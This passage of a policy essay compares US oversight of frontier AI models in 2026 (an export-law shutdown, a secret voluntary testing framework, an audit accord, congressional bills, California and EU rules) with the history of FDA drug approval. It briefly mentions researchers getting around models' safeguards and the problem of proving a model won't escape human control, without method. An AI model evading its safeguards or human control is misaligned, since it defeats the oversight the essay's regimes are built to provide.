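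The FDA also has thirty days to review the plan for a drug's first human trial, but it can stop the trial. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rejected an FDA for AI but built what a mandatory regime would most need, a government test of whether a model has become dangerous. The order does build such a test, at least for hacking. Just Security adds that the president would have needed authority from Congress to create a licence lawfully.

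### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about this, and the department sent the letter within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

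The flaw may have been serious, but outsiders don't know what the researchers found, whether anyone else confirmed it, or how much chance Anthropic had to answer. In emergencies like this, drug law lets the health secretary suspend a drug at once if it is an imminent hazard, but the secretary must then offer the company a prompt hearing.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful, because the government relied on export law, and a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server does not receive a copy of the model. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. The government and Anthropic were already in conflict. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had called its chief executive "a liar". Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needed a process that people could trust, though he doesn't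 claim that the order was retaliation.

Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to RANE (2026), the company objected to this becoming "the long-term default". In July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described officials deciding which companies could use new models early. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. The FDA can restrict a risky drug to hospitals with trained staff, but it doesn't normally choose which hospitals those are.

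Cato Institute (2026) warned that developers would now be "constantly" watching for creative enforcement. The industry had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, but PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for the kind of regulation Biden had favoured.

### A watchdog that the industry pays for

Those complaints led to a plan for steadier oversight. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Bessent helped develop it. The plan was modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it. The AI watchdog would also report to the SEC.

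Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had just published a similar plan. A body of independent technical experts would review models and work with government laboratories on tests for dangers such as hacking and biological threats. Companies would fund the body to pay for its experts and computing power. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea, although Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX are bitter rivals.

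Industry money need not ruin such a body if companies can't avoid the regulator by refusing to pay, as with the FDA's fees. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. An AI watchdog that companies could leave would have METR's problem and would also need their money. But compulsory membership isn't enough by itself. In 2009, a review that FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had missed chances to catch Allen Stanford, a financier who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud.

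The Bloomberg report left open what the watchdog would test and who would pay for the government's version.

### Rules that outsiders couldn't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, but CBS News reported that it was still secret on 10 September. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who discussed it with reporters. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities. That probably means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it. American open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt.

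The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Officials presumably wanted American open models to compete with cheap Chinese ones.

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is licensing in practice. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases this argument on the order of events. The government forced one leading developer's models offline. Two weeks later it asked another developer to hold back a release, and the company agreed. In July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a full launch. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone found a safety problem afterwards. Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open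 Questions* in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He points out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether a company that used it could also share a model with foreign governments.

He is right about the pressure, because a company that has seen a competitor's products suddenly become unavailable will think hard before refusing a request. But a proper licensing system also protects the applicant. A drug company knows the standard in advance, gets a deadline for the decision, receives reasons if the answer is no, and can ask for a hearing. Nothing public suggests that AI developers get all of these protections. The arrangement has some of the force of approval regulation but lacks the procedures that make the FDA's refusals defensible.

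Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to rely on the result. Anyone can read the FDA's standards, but someone who learns only that a model went through the federal review can't tell what the review could have caught. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train a model on them and a criminal could learn which attacks the government fears most. They have much less reason to hide which models the rules cover, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model does badly.

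Buyers may rely on the federal test anyway. A bank worried about hackers, for example, could treat it as proof of quality and refuse any model without it. That would be a mistake, because the test measures how well a model can attack computer systems, and a high score is a reason for concern. It doesn't measure whether the model gives sound answers about a loan or resists attempts to steal customers' data. A model without the federal test may also be exempt or too weak to qualify, rather than less safe. If banks started demanding the test, the voluntary scheme would become harder for developers to refuse, even if the test were no better.

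Conner's deeper worry is favouritism. An administration could let its own party's campaign use a new model before the opposing campaign, or hold back one company's release while a competitor's went ahead, and the public might never find out. He offers no evidence that either has happened. But an institution's credibility depends partly on whether people can check for favouritism, and a published rule would let them do so.

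### Auditors by New Year's Eve

At the end of September the administration tried a more cooperative approach. After a meeting with Trump, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The agreement's four commitments include stronger internal controls and independent audits, but it had no legal force and set no dates.

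A task force that the government calls the Super Intelligence Force announced the dates on 3 December. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the official who had called Anthropic's chief executive a liar. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board-level review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

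The companies will hire their own auditors, the arrangement that led to so many false pollution reports in Gujarat. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings and the companies can't easily replace a critical auditor, but the published deadlines don't cover either point.

Proposals in Congress have become much stricter since the summer. In July Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act to create uniform national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, partly to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

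By December there were three serious proposals, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how they would do it:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval. A developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing.
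- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. The commerce secretary could block a release, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve.
- A revised FRONTIER Act, now led by the Democrat Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who says developers should show that "they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If it passed in early 2027, most of it would not apply until the second half of 2028. Emergency powers to halt a model would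 begin almost at once, so for more than a year the government could halt a model without having a full testing system to base that decision on. None of the three will become law soon, because bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January and sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

### California and the European Union

California and the EU have already written binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

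Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which calls for outside evaluation in many cases. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers, test their models itself and order a model off the market.

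| Regime | Is testing mandatory? | Who tests? | Can the government block release? | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | Yes | The company, under rules the FDA enforces; the FDA checks the data | Yes | Largely, for approved drugs |
| US framework for AI | No, though refusing is risky | Federal agencies, for hacking only | Not under the order, but export controls had that effect in June | No |
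| White House accord | No | Auditors the companies hire | No | No deadline for publishing anything |
| California's SB 53 | Companies must assess risks, but choose their own tests | The developer, which must disclose any outside help | No | Summaries, with sensitive parts removed |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models | The developer, often with outsiders; the Commission can also test | Not in advance, but it can restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly not; detailed reports go to officials |

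SB 53 resembles the US drug law of 1906. A company can sell what it likes, but it has to disclose certain facts and must not make false statements about them. SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That is stricter than the 1912 drug amendment, under which sincere belief was enough, even if it was unreasonable.

The EU's rules are closer to the 1938 law: under both, a company has to test for danger and a regulator can object. But a drug company had to file an application and wait before selling, whereas an AI developer in Europe doesn't have to wait for an answer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, as the 1962 law did, though it is a safety bill and the 1962 law was mainly about whether drugs worked.

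The federal framework for AI doesn't match any stage of drug law. Expert officials can examine a product before its release, which sellers of patent medicines never had to accept. But approval regulation combines a requirement to test with the power to refuse, and the federal framework separates testing from refusal. Testing is voluntary under one order, and the only publicly known refusal so far was made under export law, after a tip from another company.

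### Who wants a gate?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style system on a podcast in October (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He argued that a company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the FDA, which takes roughly a billion dollars' worth of work, and he thinks AI companies should face at least that much (IT之家, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) adds that he doesn't expect AI development to stop, or want people to give up its benefits. He wants the developer to carry the burden of proof, and guesses that governments have only a year or two to prepare.

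Hinton is right to focus on the burden of proof, which changed between the drug laws of 1906 and 1938. The billion-dollar figure is less helpful. Drug companies spend most of that money on trials whose results experts know how to interpret, but an AI developer could spend as much and still not show that a model won't escape human control, because there is no settled test for that.

Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that somebody should check an AI product before a company gives it to 100 million people. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them, which partly answers the objection that AI models keep changing.

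Dario Amodei bases his proposal on aviation rather than medicine. In his June essay he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds "unacceptable risks". Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and that the export order came the same month. In November Amodei proposed extending the government's power to cover risky training as well as release. Aviation's practice of setting requirements for each design may suit AI better than a drug trial would, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving too much of the checking to the manufacturer.

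Rasser wants a new agency, with its own law, to review the security of frontier models. The agency would have remedies milder than a shutdown, and it would eventually accept the decisions of reviewers in allied countries. Accepting those decisions would reduce duplicate testing, but it could also spread one agency's mistake to the other countries.

AI Now, a research institute critical of the large AI companies, treats the FDA as a source of lessons rather than a blueprint. In a 2024 report, it stresses that an agency has the most influence before a product reaches the market, and that the FDA's rules cause companies to produce information they would otherwise not have. It also argues that regulators should ask whether an AI system does any good, as well as whether it is dangerous. That question is practical for medical AI and hiring software, but much harder to answer for a chatbot that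 people use for thousands of purposes.

### Who wants to keep the gate open?

Sacks's main argument is about China. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, he called it "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval. The timing doesn't support him, because the US restrictions had begun only five weeks earlier and Moonshot must have been working on its model for much longer.

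The worry is more reasonable as a forecast that reviews will get longer. If American companies lead by six months, a 30-day wait before each release would use up a sixth of that lead. But the delay wouldn't grow with each model, because a developer can work on the next one while officials test the last. A year-long review would be longer than the lead itself, and drug regulators have shown that reviews can become slow.

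Others fear what a government would do with the power. The James Madison Institute argues that if a company needs officials' approval to earn revenue, those officials can demand concessions. They might begin with sensible demands and end by controlling what models may say, as the Chinese government does. Conner shares much of this fear, although he wants more regulation and the institute wants less. Drug companies face the same imbalance with the FDA, but courts, published standards and decades of precedent protect them. The argument is therefore strongest against an approval process that depends on a president's goodwill.

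A gate can also make people less safe, because delaying a model that finds software flaws leaves those flaws open for longer. The order partly addresses this by giving trusted partners early access, but a small hospital or a volunteer software project is unlikely to be among the first chosen.

People who prefer independent standards and audits hope to avoid putting so much power in one office, but the auditors have little to work with. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a proposed federal framework relied on test methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors "that do not yet exist". The institute was especially concerned that Congress would cancel state laws before building the replacement. The December bills avoid that danger by leaving stronger state laws in place, but they don't provide the missing tests.

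### Do strict rules serve the leading firms?

In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would hurt start-ups. A fixed testing cost does fall harder on small companies. A $10 million testing programme would take 0.02% of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, and 20% at one that earns $50 million. Hinton's billion dollars would keep out nearly every company.

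Some of the companies' behaviour fits the charge. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, when it was well ahead of its competitors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2026, the leaders of several AI companies praised Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded regulator that would oversee those companies.

Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to the restrictions of June 2026, which applied to leading models and gave competitors an opportunity. The federal framework seems to burden three leading companies and exempt the makers of open models. Lawmakers have also tried to spare small firms. SB 53 applies its main duties only to large firms, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an early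 federal draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue.

These exemptions weaken the charge as it applies to start-ups that build products on other companies' models. They offer less help to a well-funded newcomer that wants to train a frontier model itself, since it would cross the thresholds just as it began to compete. Supporting a rule also doesn't prove a selfish motive, because a company that sincerely fears an accident could endorse the same bill as one that wants to shut out competitors.

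Rasser responds that leaving public decisions to companies' untested claims is itself a form of capture, and that a proper agency would be better protected against it. In June the government acted on Amazon's findings about Anthropic's models, apparently without a standard process for checking those findings. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to want the models offline.

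In August, administration officials went through the unpublished framework with executives from the leading AI companies. That gives those companies an advantage over newcomers, which can raise money for an expensive test if they know what it requires but can't plan for one that only their competitors have seen.
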